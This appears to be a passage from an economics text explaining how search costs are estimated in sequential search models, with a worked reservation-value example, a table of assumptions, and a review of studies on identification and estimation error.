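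A calculation shows how far apart the explanations can be. Suppose a shopper must visit a store before buying, her first visit is free and 76 per cent of people like her stop after it. What she learns at a store follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the second store has a mean of μ, its reservation value is μ + mσ, where m solves

c/σ = φ(m) − m(1 − Φ(m)).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. If the two stores look equally good beforehand, she stops with probability 1 − Φ(m). This probability is 76 per cent when m is about −0.71 and the cost is about 0.85σ.

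| What an economist might assume | Cost of a visit that fits the record |
|---|---|
| The stores look alike, and σ is $1 | $0.85 |
| The stores look alike, and σ is $10 | $8.50 |
| σ is $1, and she expects the first store to be $1 better | $0.27 |
| The pages are vague, so her estimates have a σ of only $0.50 | $0.42 |
| Each store has a 76% chance of being worth $1 and is otherwise worth nothing | Anything below $0.76 |

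In the last row, people stop because most first visits go well, and we can infer almost nothing about the cost of a search from the record. The third row matters for books, because many buyers went straight to Amazon. In *Consumer Search on the Internet*, De los Santos (2008) found that allowing for buyers' tendency to visit some shops more than others lowered the estimated cost of a search from $1.80 to $0.90.

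### Estimating search costs

Economists who estimate search costs from individual records usually start from Weitzman's model. *The Sequential Search Model* (Ursu, Seiler and Honka, 2023) explains how to divide a product's value into a part the shopper knows before she visits and a part she learns only by visiting. A computer then draws many possible values of the second part for each shopper and looks for the preferences and costs that make the recorded searches and purchases most likely. A simulated shopper matches a real one if she visits the same products in the same order, stops at the same point and buys the same thing.

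The order of visits helps economists separate shoppers' prior beliefs from their search costs. If every visit costs the same, the cost lowers all reservation values equally and cannot affect which product shoppers visit first. An economist can therefore infer from first visits what shoppers liked beforehand, and then infer the cost from the share who stop after one visit.

But it indicates the cost only relative to σ. People may stop often because visits are costly or because visits rarely reveal anything important, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the data. Many researchers set σ to 1. Ursu and colleagues warn that the resulting costs cannot be converted into money, and that such a model should not be used to predict what would happen if search became free.

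A better solution is to find something that changes the cost of a visit without changing what the visit reveals. Suppose a higher fare adds $1 to the cost of visiting the second store in the example. The share who stop after the first store rises from 76 to 97 per cent if σ is $1, but only to 80 per cent if σ is $10. Researchers can therefore work out σ from the size of the response, and then the original cost. Ursu and colleagues cite a study of car buyers that uses the distance to each dealer in this way, and suggest that a product's position on a web page could serve the same purpose.

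None of this deals with uninformative pages, for which Sato and Shirakawa's method gives a range of possible costs instead of one figure.

Estimates of search costs also depend on which search rule the economist assumes. Using only textbook prices, Hong and Shum (2006) estimated that the median buyer's cost per search was $2.32 if buyers fixed the number of sellers in advance, and $29.40 if they decided after each price whether to continue. Honka and Chintagunta (2015), in *Simultaneous or Sequential*, show how to tell which rule American car insurance customers follow, even without knowing the order in which they obtained their quotes. Customers with a single quote should have unusually low prices if they decide after each quote whether to continue, but typical prices if they fix the number of quotes beforehand.

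Calculating the estimates adds further errors. The equation for m has no simple solution, so many researchers look up approximate values in a table. In *An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model*, Koiso and Otani (2024) compared this method with one that solves the equation as part of the estimation, using simulated shoppers who followed Pandora's rule exactly. With 1,000 shoppers, the table method still overestimated the search cost by about 30 per cent and the new method by about 17 per cent, but the new method was slower and estimated preferences less accurately.

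Even a well-estimated search cost may reflect more than time and effort. In an online experiment, Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues (2024, *Search Costs and Context Effects*) raised the scale of the prices but kept the work of obtaining each quote the same. The estimated search cost rose with the prices. An estimate from book buyers may therefore be too low for car buyers, even if looking at another seller takes both groups equally long.
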